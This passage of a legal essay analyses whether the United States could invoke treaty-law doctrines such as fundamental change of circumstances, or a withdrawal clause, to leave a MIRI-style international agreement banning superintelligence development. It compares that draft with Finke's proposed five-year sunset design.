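Now suppose China vetoes the change. After thirty days the ban returns to 10^24, and the agreement no longer stops the dangerous runs. The 1997 judgment left open whether a state may use Article 62 once the treaty's own means of adjustment have failed. The United States could argue that it may, as Ali did about the Energy Charter Treaty.

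But its obligations would be the same as on the day it signed. Its best argument would be that complying had become pointless, because it was giving up large training runs and admitting inspectors without getting any protection in return. This is probably the strongest argument against the draft, and it could justify suspending some of the monitoring. It would not obviously justify ending the whole agreement, because the general ban on building superintelligence applies to runs of any size and would matter more than before.

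The United States could also withdraw under Article XV, since the new method would easily count as an extraordinary event. The other parties could not honestly certify that the United States was unable to build dangerous AI, because one chip would be enough to build it. But although Article XV requires a withdrawing state to cooperate with their efforts to certify this, it does not expressly make withdrawal depend on their success.

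### If the danger is solved

Suppose instead that ten years after the treaty is signed, American researchers show how to build superintelligence that reliably does what its operators intend. The United States wants to lift the limits, and China refuses.

The United States could easily show that the danger was an essential basis of its own consent. In the preamble to the earlier version, the parties are "alarmed by the prospect" that superintelligence would kill everyone, and they want to prevent its creation "under present conditions". Scher and colleagues write that the agreement should last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. No government seems likely to accept such burdensome limits without that fear.

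Article 62, however, refers to the parties' joint consent, and China may have had other fears. Scher and colleagues expect some governments to support a halt because of unemployment, misuse or the concentration of power, even if they do not fear losing control of AI. A superintelligence that reliably obeyed American instructions might make China feel less safe. The United States would therefore have to show that the shared basis of the agreement was the danger of losing control, which it had since removed. The preamble of the earlier version would help.

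The plea would probably still fail because the parties had foreseen success. In explaining their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a research field with a record of solving such problems over several years and wide agreement that its methods work. However, none of the draft's fifteen articles ends the agreement when these conditions are met.

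The International Law Commission's 1963 draft would have helped the United States, because it barred a party from invoking a foreseen change only if the treaty also provided for that change. Kolb's reason for the stricter final rule is that parties who stay silent about a foreseen change cannot think it fundamental. That reason fits badly here, because the end of the danger would be about as fundamental as a change can be. China could also argue that the agreement did provide for the change, because the Council may raise the thresholds. That is true, but China could veto the increase.

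Article XV would not help much either. A state may decide for itself that its supreme interests are in jeopardy, but it would be odd to claim this because a danger had disappeared. If the United States left the treaty to build superintelligence, it would first have to give up the chips it needed.

It would also be difficult to prove that the danger had gone. Finke warns that companies with money at stake would try to satisfy any condition for lifting the limits, whether or not AI had become safe. Other actors might want to keep the limits and could cause AI accidents to prevent their removal. A tribunal would hear experts from both sides. In 1997, scientific uncertainty counted against Hungary because it wanted to stop performing the treaty, and here uncertainty would count against the United States for the same reason.

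Finke's study is mainly about when limits should end. It surveys treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and finds that none of them specifies criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mostly concern a state that wants to leave before then. Finke rates withdrawal for extraordinary events as good for preserving sovereignty, but hard to verify and poor at tracking whether AI has become safe.

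Finke therefore recommends an agreement that ends after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not settle those conditions in time, they could agree to a two-year extension or let the agreement end. Any party could withdraw sooner because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

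Under those terms, the United States could refuse to extend the agreement without having to prove that the danger had gone. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, China could keep the limits in place by refusing to change them. Article 62 would still apply during the five years, but a state that could leave in four months would gain almost nothing by invoking it.
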